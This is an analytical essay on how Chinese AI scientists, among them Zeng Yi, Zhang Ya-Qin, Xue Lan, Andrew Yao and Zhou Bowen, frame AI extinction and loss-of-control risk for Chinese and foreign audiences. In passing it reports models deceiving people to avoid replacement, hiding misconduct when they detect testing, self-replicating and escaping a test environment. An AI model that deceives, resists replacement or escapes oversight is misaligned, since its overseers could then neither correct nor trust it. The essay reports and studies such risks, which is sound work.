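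Chen and the editors helped set these proportions. Chen opened by asking Zhang to defend an earlier prediction about robots, and the headline repeats that prediction. The article includes no question about loss of control. But an editor ordered to remove alarming material would hardly have kept the comparison with nuclear weapons. The comparison is less forceful coming straight after deepfakes and hallucination, because nobody explains why false videos call for the same caution as nuclear warheads.

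Chen's question is also ambiguous, because 当前AI发展的最大风险 can mean either the greatest danger that AI now poses or the greatest danger to AI's progress. Zhang answered that separate systems would be bad for everyone's development, which fits the second meaning better. If he understood the question that way, he did not rank geopolitics above extinction. "These" in his remark about problems that can be overcome could likewise refer to every technical risk, or only to the deepfakes and false output in the article's list.

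### What Zhang writes in Chinese

Zhang is more specific about catastrophe when he addresses readers directly than when a reporter presents his views. In a 2024 text on the website of his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he sorts the dangers into false information, models that go out of control or fall into the wrong hands, and 生存风险, "existential risk". He compares existential risk to nuclear weapons and pandemics, which gives some of the reasoning missing from the Global Times article. He also describes the first two IDAIS meetings and repeats the Oxford demand to shut down any system that crosses a red line. He rejects the view, which he says is common among technologists, that regulators should wait until the technology is finished, and warns that it may be too late by then.

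*人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"; Zhang, 2024) appeared seventeen days after the *Science* paper. It covers technical trends, AGI and driverless cars, then makes five proposals on governance, including setting red lines against "catastrophic risk". Zhang reproduces the Beijing bans on self-replication and power seeking but replaces those on weapons, cyberattacks and deception with an ellipsis. The two bans he kept concern machines acting on their own. A cautious author would probably have cut those first and kept the ones on weapons and cyberattacks.

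In a late 2025 editorial in the journal 科技导报, *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), Zhang (2025) predicted that the world would soon have eight to ten leading developers of general-purpose models, three or four of them Chinese. Roughly a fifth of the text is about risk, nearly twice the share in the Global Times interview. Zhang writes that the risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields has risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by models, escape from constraints and resistance to human oversight are becoming more prominent, especially when developers upgrade their models. Whether or not he signed the Shanghai statement, he presents its main concern to Chinese readers here under his own name.

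His popular interviews are much more optimistic. In early 2026 he spoke to Laoban Lianbo, a business channel on the social media platform Weibo. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in Beijing, he hoped that in about ten years people might work two days a week without a pay cut. He also said that governance, ethics and human choices would shape how people use AI. The conference's English summary doesn't mention catastrophe, though it may have left something out. The following month he signed the warning about AI-enabled attacks in London.

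### Contradiction or emphasis

| Subject | Zhang to Chinese readers | Zhang in English or in signed texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "Existential risk" (2024); comparison with nuclear weapons (2024, 2025) | Extinction sentence (2023); "catastrophic consequences" (2026) | None |
| Greatest risk | AI isolation (2025) | Misuse and loss of control get most space in the joint statements | Emphasis |
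| Technical risks | "Can be overcome" (2025); deception and resistance growing (late 2025) | Manageable for now, but about to rise quickly (2024) | Emphasis |
| Money for risk research | At least 10 percent (2024) | 10 percent in his own speech (2024); a third in the statements he signed (2023, 2024) | Contradiction, but not between audiences |
| Superintelligence | AI should surpass human intelligence and also be kind (2024) | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees (2025) | Unclear |

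The clearest conflict is between the spending figures. In Beijing in March 2024, Zhang and his fellow signatories asked developers to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Less than two weeks later, he asked for 10 percent. He may have meant 10 percent of a slightly different total, but that would hardly explain the gap. He gave the lower figure both in Chinese and in a speech reported in English, so he was not adjusting it to his audience. The lower figure was probably his own, and he had signed on to the group's figure in Beijing.

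Zhang's position on superintelligence is harder to judge. In the 2024 text he set the goal of AI that exceeds human intelligence and ability while sharing human values. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which he signed the next year, calls for a ban on building such a system for now. He may want a benevolent superintelligence but oppose building one before anyone knows how to make it benevolent, or he may have changed his mind. But his editorial for Chinese readers, published at about the same time as the statement, warns of the danger without mentioning a ban, the most drastic remedy he had endorsed. It advises China to keep pursuing efficient models, new designs and low prices.

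### The London statement on Zhang's website

Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the London statement in Chinese on 27 May 2026, more than five weeks after the meeting ended. The headline names Bengio, Yao and Zhang and calls for preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society. The institute's short introduction keeps the statement's one-year forecast about cyberattacks and its warning that the world is not ready. It also mentions loss of control (失控), which comes from the statement's closing paragraph, making the point easier for Chinese readers to notice.

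Tsinghua University announced the declaration in English a week later and described discussions about "stopping societal-scale harms stemming from AI-enabled attacks". The message is much the same as in the Chinese headline, and neither version is reassuring. But few people read an institute's news page, and this item appears next to one celebrating the "unlimited possibilities" of AI agents.

### Xue at the Sanders panel

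On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, held a public discussion at the Capitol about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The panel was livestreamed and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal spoke, and Xue and Zeng Yi joined online from China.

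Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting the two Chinese speakers. He replied that if Donald Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). The Washington Post called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial.

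The China-focused newsletter Pekingnology published the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders first asked Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger whether AI threatens the human race, and whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it wipes out humanity. He instead asked Xue whether the international community had come together effectively to deal with the threat.

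Xue said it had tried, but "not enough and not very effective". He attributed this to people being unable to see all the risks ahead, technology changing faster than governance, and geopolitics keeping the major AI countries from designing guardrails together. Asked what China was doing, he described a system that acts quickly, accepts some holes and fixes them later. He said it "still has weaknesses and problems here and there".

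Xue said it was inaccurate to describe AI as a race between the United States and China, and he proposed joint work on safety standards, technology and protocols. He used the word "frightening" once, about a world in which a few countries and companies own the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing. He never mentioned extinction or machines escaping control, although the event was about human extinction.

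Sanders didn't ask Xue to, and Xue, a policy scholar, answered questions about policy, though he could still have brought it up. Zeng told the audience that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the call to stop superintelligence, and Xue neither disputed nor repeated this.

Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, later published its own English version of his answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In the newsletter's transcript, Xue calls AI a change that "we must learn how to cope with", but the institute's version has "embrace" instead of "cope with". The institute may have worked from his prepared notes, since its wording is tidier throughout. In a separate news item, though, it wrote that all four speakers regarded uncontrollable AI as "a plausible outcome" and not distant science fiction, which is a stronger warning than Xue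 gave in any of his answers.

### Xue in Chinese

Xue had delivered a similar message five weeks before the panel, at the China Development Forum in Beijing. According to the official summary by Zhao, Wu and Xu (2026), in *人工智能治理*, he discussed OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents. Researchers had examined 3,984 "skills", add-ons that give such agents new abilities, and found security problems in 36.8 percent. Xue also warned that agents hallucinate when they reason and act, and that they will displace more workers. He wanted regulators to focus less on AI's output and more on its actions, with limits on agents' permissions and constant monitoring.

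The published summary of Xue's remarks does not mention loss of control, but the summary of another speaker's remarks on the same panel does. Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, said that people must "resolutely" stop AI from developing the ability to escape human control. A ban on the subject therefore cannot explain Xue's silence at the forum, or in Washington, where he could speak freely to a sympathetic host. He talked about governance in both places, as he had in 2021, when he told an interviewer for Schwarzman College's *薛澜* that innovation and governance were the two wheels on which AI develops.

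In July he was far blunter in an interview with People's Daily, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divides AI's dangers into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He calls loss of control "the most concerning one" and says that it has already begun to emerge. He also says that many people fear the most advanced models have entered a dangerous phase, and that a growing number in the industry wonder whether it is time to pause.

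The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether a pause could work. Xue did not answer directly but explained the fear behind the idea, which is that AI might keep improving itself without human engineers until nobody knew how capable it could become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. His position is close to the first of the Beijing red lines, which he had signed more than two years earlier.

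Xi had spoken of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July, and Xue had just visited the exhibition there when People's Daily interviewed him that month. Some of what he said may have become easier to say since April, but his concern about losing control was not new. He, Zhang and others had warned of it in the 2024 *Science* paper, and within a week Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) had provided a full Chinese translation.

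Xue's portrait of China changed the most between Washington and People's Daily. He told Sanders about weaknesses in Chinese regulation. He told Yang that no other country was as proactive and that China "quickly introduces relevant laws and regulations" when problems appear, although he repeated that governance everywhere tends to lag behind technology. In April he stressed the interests that China and the United States share. In July he saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States and praised Xi's vision and foresight. Yang's questions invited much of this, including one about what AI governance shows about the party. Xue could have given these answers out of courtesy, conviction or caution, and we can't tell which from the transcript. But he described a greater danger at home than abroad, which is the opposite of what we would expect if censorship alone explained the differences.

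### Television

A brief search found no transcripts of CCTV interviews with Zhang or Xue. The closest match is a February 2025 report from the AI summit in Paris by CGTN, China's international broadcaster. Xue speaks a few sentences in it, saying that "the solution is in our hands" and that people can decide how far and how fast to go. He names no danger, but the reporter criticises the summit's declaration for ignoring the scientific and political consensus about risks from smarter-than-human AI. The report is in English for foreign viewers, although Xue's institute reposted it for Chinese readers under a Chinese headline.

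Either man may have spoken on CCTV many times without leaving a transcript, since broadcasters rarely publish them. It is unknown whether they have warned its viewers about loss of control, or whether a producer has ever cut such a warning. Xue was able to give one in his July interview with People's Daily, but CCTV reaches many people who don't read that newspaper.

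## Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi before foreign and Chinese audiences

Zeng Yi has warned of human extinction in his own statements, in both English and Chinese. Andrew Yao has signed more of the IDAIS statements than anyone else in China but has said much less in his own words. These two have given the strongest warnings, so if Chinese scientists generally soften their warnings at home, the difference should be clearest in their statements.

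### Zeng in English

In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" would exist in both the short and long term. He added that people had not yet given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that opposes building superintelligence, quotes these lines in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had reason to pick striking quotations. But it took them from Global Times, whose English edition printed Zeng's speech within a day. Zeng went further than his government, but China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also warned the council about AI. He compared it to a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to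 "press the stop button at critical moments".

Zeng made much the same argument at the Sanders panel in Washington in April 2026. MIRI quotes him as saying that nobody has the scientific evidence or "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out a catastrophe.

Zeng's academic work is more demanding than the statements he has signed. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues measure a danger by how much of humanity it affects, how badly, and how long recovery would take, and they define an existential risk as one at the maximum on all three. They consider only disasters that AI itself causes, which excludes, for example, a nuclear strike by a country that fears a rival's AI. They criticise the Beijing red lines, which Zeng had signed, as "somewhat ad hoc" and lacking a theory to justify them.

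They also say that existing rules in the European Union, China and the United States mainly address specific harms and may not fully cover threats to humanity's existence. This is a mild criticism of Chinese regulation, in English, from a member of China's national AI governance committee.

### Why Zeng signed the pause letter

Two months before the UN speech, Zeng told Chinese readers why he had signed the letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. Shen (2023) interviewed him in *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi") for Wen Hui Bao, a Shanghai daily in the same state-owned group as The Paper.

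Zeng said that generative AI was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said AI companies were all building large models, but few talked about how to prevent harm. He thought a pause was necessary because people were not ready for the risks and had already begun experimenting "too early and too aggressively". He said six months was only a proposal, and he did not think it was enough time to think the risks through and guard against them. But even a partly successful pause, he said, would be better than no preparation. He considered AI's potential threats as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

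He did not mention extinction. When Shen asked whether people could always control AI and keep it as a tool, he replied, "We have no choice," then discussed testing, ethical rules and responsible deployment. They also talked about fake information, care for the elderly and schooling. Zeng advised parents anxious to start their children on AI early to let them study psychology and philosophy instead.

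Compared with the UN speech, this looks like softening. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since Shen asked mostly about the chatbots of the day, which Zeng described as tools that seem intelligent but have no real understanding. He says this abroad too. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, his English slides hosted by a Japanese institute, describes machine intelligence that "seems to be intelligent but actually not" and lists AI that can evolve by itself separately, under long-term risks. But the subject doesn't fully explain the difference, because at the UN he said that extinction was a risk in the short term as well.

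Shen softened the letter more than Zeng did. In an article on the same newspaper page, she quoted its question about whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. But she told readers that the signatories were not really worried about AI overtaking human intelligence, but about it dissolving the meaning of human life. She also quoted Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who thought there was no need to worry too much because people had handled new technologies many times before. Yet she gave Geoffrey Hinton's warnings plenty of space, and the editor asked in a note whether humanity might be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence.

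Zeng spoke frankly about how to respond to the danger, telling readers of an official newspaper that laboratories should pause and that the pause the letter proposed was too short. In May 2023 such a pause would have had little effect on Chinese companies, since none of them had a model as strong as GPT-4 and the letter covered only more powerful systems. But Zeng also criticized companies that build first and think about safety later, and he did not limit that criticism to foreign ones.

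### Superintelligence in People's Daily

The best match for the Sanders panel is an interview with Zeng that ran in People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, on 9 January, less than four months earlier. In Peng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), Peng Fei, a commentator for the paper, asked Zeng why so many scientists and public figures had signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Chinese website of Global Times reposted the interview.

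Zeng said that superintelligence would develop a consciousness of its own, and that people would find many of its thoughts and actions hard to understand and even harder to control. He hoped it would be "super-altruistic", but asked what would happen if it were "super-evil". He said researchers had found that mainstream language models used deception to protect themselves when they faced replacement. He found it "even more shocking" that models that realised they were being tested deliberately hid their misconduct. He asked what we should expect of superintelligence if today's AI already behaves this way.

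Peng raised the standard objection that past technological revolutions had also caused alarm, yet people had ended up enjoying the benefits and avoiding the worst harm. Zeng answered that superintelligence was different because no earlier tool could think independently and outperform its makers. He said the risks went far beyond jobs, privacy and education, and that "the most central risk lies in alignment failure and loss of control". Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. Even a small mismatch, he said, could have catastrophic results once a very capable system acted on it. He added that the internet contains a great deal of bad human behaviour, which superintelligence would inevitably learn.

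Developers can handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and false information by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and retesting it. For the long term, they rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng thought this method would very probably fail with superintelligence. He proposed instead building systems that develop moral intuition and empathy by themselves, which nobody knows how to do.

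Zeng gave People's Daily readers more reasons for alarm than appear in the quotations from Washington. In particular, he told them that current models already deceive people. His answers run to roughly 1,300 Chinese characters, nearly all about the danger or how to reduce it. By comparison, the dangers of the technology itself took up 5 percent of Zhang Ya-Qin's Global Times interview.

Peng himself warned that the effects of a "loss of control" (失控) would cross borders, and asked how to stop blind competition from causing one. He used the phrase six months before Xi used it about AI in Shanghai, so a party commentator could evidently raise the subject without waiting for the leader.

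### The English excerpts

China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, gave foreign readers a milder version of the interview. *Superintelligence development* (2026) appeared online in February with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", and in print the next day. The newspaper published excerpts without Peng's questions, which accounts for some of the cuts.

| Point | People's Daily (Chinese) | China Daily (English) | The English is |
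|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by current models | Two findings, one of them "even more shocking" | Missing | Weaker |
| The central risk | "Alignment failure and loss of control" | Missing, though "catastrophic consequences" remains | Weaker |
| Control of superintelligence | "Even harder" than understanding it | "Less controllable" | Weaker |
| An AI arms race | The harm would be "incalculable" | Something to prevent | Weaker |
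| What the open letter asks for | 暂缓, "hold off" | A temporary "prohibition" | Stronger |
| Who is most responsible | "Developed countries" with advanced technology | Countries with advanced AI | Broader |

China Daily's version cuts the two findings about deception, which were the only evidence in the interview that the danger had already begun to appear, but keeps Zeng's remark just after them that people fear the unknown. Without the findings, he seems to be worrying about something purely hypothetical. Whoever made the cuts may only have wanted a shorter article. But if officials wanted Chinese scientists to sound alarmed abroad and calm at home, their English newspaper worked against that by making Zeng sound less alarmed to foreign readers.

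In the last row, Zeng told Chinese readers that "developed countries" had a special duty not to build superintelligence blindly. China calls itself a developing country, so he was referring to America and its allies. Peng had prompted this by saying that some developed countries had their "foot to the floor". The warning in the English version is weaker and applies to any country with advanced AI, including China.

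### Praise for China's initiatives

Near the end of the interview, Zeng says that China advocates a "community with a shared future for mankind" and a similar community in cyberspace, stresses coordinating development and safety, and has proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. He says all of this deserves to be promoted and practised worldwide.

Zeng may well have meant his praise of the initiative, which China's foreign ministry issued in October 2023. The text quoted by MIRI supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and just before praising the initiative, Zeng called for an efficient international body with the power to act. He also advises the government on AI, so he may have helped shape the policies he was recommending.

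But the sentence reads like an official speech. It strings together several party slogans that Zeng's argument doesn't need. Peng had asked whether countries could cooperate, not what China had done. The sentence may have been ordinary courtesy, or Zeng or an editor may have thought that an article calling for slower development needed some sign of loyalty. Chinese newspapers often edit interviews heavily, so the words may not be Zeng's.

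The news reports of two talks he gave in Beijing in July 2026 contain no such praise, so not every outlet required it, though reporters could have left it out. People's Daily may have stricter customs than other outlets. He may have included the praise out of conviction, custom or both, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

If the praise was a concession, it was a small one, taking up about 5 percent of Zeng's answers. He ends by warning that it would be better to slow down a little and make the foundations of safety solid than to rush for quick results and lead humanity into danger that is 万劫不复, a Buddhist phrase for ruin from which there is no return. China Daily's wording is "irreversible".

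### Two talks in July 2026

On 4 July 2026, Zeng spoke at the World Peace Forum, an international security conference in Beijing. Guancha, a nationalist news site popular in China, reported the talk under the headline *曾毅:AI取代人类,并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* ("Zeng Yi: The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed"). The headline is almost a translation of what he told the Security Council three years earlier. Within about half an hour, another account on Sina, a large commercial news portal, reposted the article with the same warning as its headline.

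According to Guancha, Zeng said people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He said no AI would ever be completely safe, so people should never let it make decisions for them. He expected loss of control to begin when people chose to give up their responsibility, starting with AI agents that act on their behalf.

Zeng may have given this talk in English. According to the Chinese report, he said that nobody can build an AI that is 数学上可能安全, "mathematically possibly safe", which makes little sense and could be a mistranslation of "provably safe". If he did speak in English, the article is better evidence of Guancha's editorial choices than of how Zeng talks to Chinese audiences. Its editors put his extinction warning from an international conference in a headline for Chinese readers, thirteen days before Xi's speech on loss of control.

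Three weeks later, Zeng was much milder. At a forum on AI ethics during the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology, he called AI a mirror of human society. China News Service (2026) reports in *人工智能安全风险凸显* that he said a model's behaviour reflects statistical patterns in its training data, not values it has formed for itself. His team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour, and current models displayed fewer than 30. He concluded that many risks had not yet come to light. The report does not quote him on extinction.

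The occasion explains the change in Zeng's language better than the official line does. Other speakers at the forum discussed faulty products, failing infrastructure and inequality, and Zeng presented data on what models do. Xi had already spoken by then, so if Zeng had been adjusting his language to the official line, he should have become bolder. Loss of control was also hardly a forbidden subject, since the reporters opened with an example of it, in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

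Zeng's hopes, like his fears, are consistent across audiences. He told the forum that models need an inner capacity for empathy and moral judgment as well as external rules. His English paper with colleagues also combines these approaches. The first aims at "harmonious symbiosis" between people and AI that shares their values. The second starts from distrust and sets limits that should hold even if those values fail.

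### Yao on models that deceive

Yao's best-known individual warning dates from June 2025. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, calling for attention to "existential risks". MIRI quotes him from a report in the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, but does not mention the event, the audience or the language he spoke. A search did not find the original remarks. Without them, the quotation can't count as evidence of what Yao says either abroad or at home.

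A month later he signed the Shanghai statement, which was about AI systems that deceive their makers. He had already raised the same worry on his own, so he was not just accepting what other people had drafted.

Yao's name is also on Chinese texts about AI catastrophe. In its introduction to the Chinese translation of the 2024 *Science* paper, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management names Yao, Bengio and Hinton as the three Turing Award winners who led the work. Gu's Global Times article on the Shanghai statement named Yao in its headline. Chinese readers could easily learn that he worries about AI, though mostly from texts he co-wrote or co-signed.

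### Yao in the business press

The closest thing to a domestic interview is one Yao gave to Yicai at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, days after he signed the statement there. *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports it in English. Yao said AGI was arriving faster than expected. He thought safety was especially important because AI lacks the "theoretical guarantees" of traditional algorithms.

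This point comes from his own field, computer science, where researchers can often prove that a conventional algorithm will give the right answer for every possible input, or finish within a certain number of steps. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large model that has learned its behaviour from data. Testers can check many cases, but they can't rule out that the model will behave differently in one they haven't tried.

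He was more careful about loss of control. He said that "several experts" had argued that AI might become smarter than people and hard to control, though he had endorsed that view himself in writing that same month. He may have left himself out from modesty, or Jin may have summarised him loosely. He added that nobody could predict how AI would change society, but that people everywhere could have better lives if governments and developers managed safety well.

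Four of the article's five paragraphs on Yao's views are about the arrival of AGI, its risks and the need to govern it. In the fifth, Yao praises Shanghai as a place to do that work, partly because it can attract experts from overseas. He says nothing about China's scientific strength or about training young researchers, his other major public role. Jin describes the Shanghai statement as a call to keep AI under human control but does not mention its claim that some systems already deceive their makers.

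One article from a conference on AI governance can't represent everything Yao tells Chinese audiences. A search found no full Chinese text of a speech by him on AI and no transcript of an interview with CCTV, so it is unknown how much he usually talks about risk compared with talent and national science.

Reporters' choices about what to cover can also give different impressions of Yao's views. Sheehan noted that Yao, at the same conference a year earlier, argued for urgently shifting research toward safety. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reported instead that he had warned about data security, one of the kinds of anquan that Chinese officials discuss most comfortably. A reader who saw only that headline would think data security was Yao's main worry. The article's subtitle also credits him with saying that global output could grow tenfold if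 AI made everyone ten times as productive.

### The danger and the remedy

Zeng is among the scientists who warn most strongly in international settings, and he is no quieter in Chinese ones, which is evidence against a general gap between what these scientists say at home and abroad. His most detailed explanation of how AI could escape control is in People's Daily. Yao's record is too thin to show a trend, but it suggests the same. In the remark that CHAI published after the Oxford meeting, he only asked the world to work together, while in the Yicai interview he at least raised the possibility that people could lose control.

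Zeng does change his advice. In Washington, he said he had backed a call to stop superintelligence. In a People's Daily interview about that call, he recommended slowing down "a little", and neither he nor Peng told readers he had signed it. Zhang Ya-Qin similarly left the ban out of his late 2025 editorial.

Caution could explain this. A ban would stop Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, and demanding one would be awkward in the newspaper of a party that wants China to lead in AI. One can warn about machines that deceive people without accusing anyone in Beijing. But Zeng may also have given officials the advice they were most likely to take. Peng himself told readers about the statement without criticising it, so the subject was not off limits.

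In 2023, when the leading models were all American, Zeng told Wen Hui Bao readers that a six-month halt was too short. By 2026 Chinese companies were much closer to the frontier and had far more to lose from a halt. If there is a taboo, it is probably on proposing to stop China's own laboratories rather than on saying that AI could end humanity.

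## Laboratory heads and senior academicians speaking in China

Zeng Yi specialises in AI ethics, so warning people about AI is part of his job. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen lead state-backed laboratories that build large models, so they would lose more from a halt. Zhang Bo and Wu Hequan are academicians (members of China's national academies of science and engineering), and officials ask academicians for advice.

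Logogram reviewed what Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo have said about AI risk, mostly in Chinese. It chose them partly because they are among the scientists who speak about it most, so their statements are good evidence of what a senior scientist can say in China but not of what most senior scientists say.

### Huang Tiejun, from superbrain to shield

In 2015, Huang published an essay on the "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier, because engineers could copy the brain physically or simulate it. Electronic parts can be faster and smaller than neurons, and machines can work without rest, cooperate in any number and keep improving themselves. Huang expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them, and he expected AGI to arrive around 2045.

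He was mostly hopeful. He thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that people could escape their physical limits by merging with it. But he admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2015 he counted self-improvement among the superbrain's strengths, but in 2024 he signed the Beijing statement, which would forbid self-improvement without human approval.

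Huang expressed more concern in a paper he co-wrote, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper, published in a Chinese engineering journal, warned that humanity might face major dangers in the age of AGI from three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. It proposed assessing an AGI's abilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly limiting its basic values while it was still at the research stage. It also called for developers to select the AGI's motives and give it human values once it was in use.

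The paper's last author is Gao Wen, who put his name to this Chinese warning about AGI two years before the first IDAIS meeting. He is not a listed IDAIS signatory, and in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. He could consider AGI distant and still want to prepare for its dangers.

The journal printed the paper in a series on AI that is 安全 ("safe" or "secure") and 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), a term that usually means free of foreign technology. This official wording made an alarming subject look routine, because a reader skimming the contents page would have expected a paper about hackers or imported chips.

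Logogram finds the paper confused. The paper uses "consciousness" to mean a humanlike ability to learn in one place and the means by which a machine evades control in another. It calls evolutionary algorithms, which select the best of many random variations, a "feasible route" to human values, but says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work. The paper takes the danger seriously but offers no workable plan.

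In his later remarks, Huang says AI scares him because it "learns pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people. He distinguishes sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser, and counts the flood of low-quality AI text among the slow ones. In 2024 he predicted that within twenty years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and asked, "What will be left for us to do?"

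His proposed response to AI risk has changed. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and in a mid-2025 interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram considers this implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. But he also said that the right response to risk was to speed up defence rather than slow down progress. Asked whether it was contradictory (矛盾, literally "spear-shield") to push capability and safety at once, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear for fear of its sharpness.

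The comparison suits fraud and hacking, where one person attacks and another can defend, but not the AI Huang himself predicts, which would be better than people at everything, including finding gaps in their defences. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the Beijing red lines, which rule out certain abilities however good the defences are. Huang may have changed his mind about slowing down, or he may have found a position that is more comfortable for the chairman of a state-backed laboratory. He gave no sign of regretting signing the pause letter.

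He has also called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted anyone would. Taken literally, that is more than the one-third of research budgets he endorsed in Beijing. His own laboratory, BAAI, has not followed this advice, since it has not been a major producer of safety research.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou's laboratory does much more of this work. He introduced his 45-degree law at the World AI Conference in July 2024. That December, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), with Zhou as senior author, set it out in English in *Towards AI-45° Law*. In their graph, actual progress is far below the 45-degree line on which safety and capability would advance together. They call the result "crippled AI". Developers wait until a model is finished and someone has found its flaws, then patch them one by one.

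The lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety low, contains the "red line" dangers. Yang and colleagues take these from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing and say they could become "existential threats to humanity". A "yellow line", a set of early warnings, comes before the red line. Models need only basic testing until they reach the yellow line, and must meet stricter requirements once they cross it.

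An angle on a graph depends on the units, and safety and capability share no natural unit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), again including Zhou, use scores on both axes, marked from 0.5 to 0.9, in slides for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. That makes the angle measurable, but a safety score of 0.8 isn't necessarily enough for a model with a capability score of 0.8. A model that starts 0.2 behind on safety will also stay 0.2 behind if both scores rise at the same rate. The law is therefore more useful as a criticism of priorities than as a rule for inspectors to apply.

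To get back to the line, Yang and colleagues propose three layers of technique. The first roughly aligns a model with human values, for example by training it on good answers. The second lets people inspect and correct the model's reasoning as it works. The third has the model review its own decisions and predict what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Logogram objects that this is a list of research areas rather than a plan, and that some of the techniques are goals nobody has reached yet.

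More recently Zhou has called for a shift from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", the "safe by design" approach that the Shanghai signatories asked for in 2025. His main example is his laboratory's SafeWork programme, but its technology is still well short of that goal. Logogram notes that the programme's key model, SafeWork-R1, went through much the same training as other leading language models.

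Zhou gives no date for a catastrophe, but his laboratory employs people to look for early signs of one. At the 2025 World AI Conference, it released a risk framework written with Concordia AI and a report on tests of 18 leading models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones across seven areas of risk. These areas include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, "strategic deception and scheming", and AI research that no human controls.

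That same week, Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an English article from the state news agency's business service, gave foreign readers a tamer account. It lists the hidden risks of AI as "model hallucinations, data leaks, and misuse", and describes students at the laboratory trying to trick models with questions about an imaginary "Azkaban Desert" in Africa and an allergy drug in pregnancy. It also says that safety should not stay above the 45-degree line for long, because that would hold back development and industry. Zhou may have said this himself, since he presents the law as a balance. But the December paper is almost entirely about safety falling behind, and the Xinhua article does not connect the law to human extinction.

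Zhou's statements to Chinese and American readers in 2026 differed in a similar way. In June, Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reported on an article he had written for China Cyberspace, the internet regulator's official magazine. He complained that companies build models first and add guardrails later, and said that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought. In August, he told TIME that safety is "not a brake on AI innovation" but part of the infrastructure that innovation needs. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) also reports that he chairs a new working group on frontier AI risks at China's cybersecurity standards body and wants the United States and China to share testing methods and incident reports.

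Zhou's two messages are compatible, and a short magazine profile leaves little room for criticism. Still, he was harder on AI companies in front of the officials who regulate them than in front of Americans. His criticism of Chinese laboratories appeared in the regulator's own magazine, which suggests that such criticism is not forbidden. He wants the laboratories to do their work in a different order, but he has not asked them to stop.

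### What Zhang Bo means by losing control

Zhang Bo helped found AI research in China, setting up a group at Tsinghua in 1978. In November 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that people had always expected to lose control only when machines came close to human intelligence. Logogram translates his next remark from the Chinese as "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". The state newspaper China Daily (2022) again gives a milder version, "it appears as though we've started to lose control sooner than expected".

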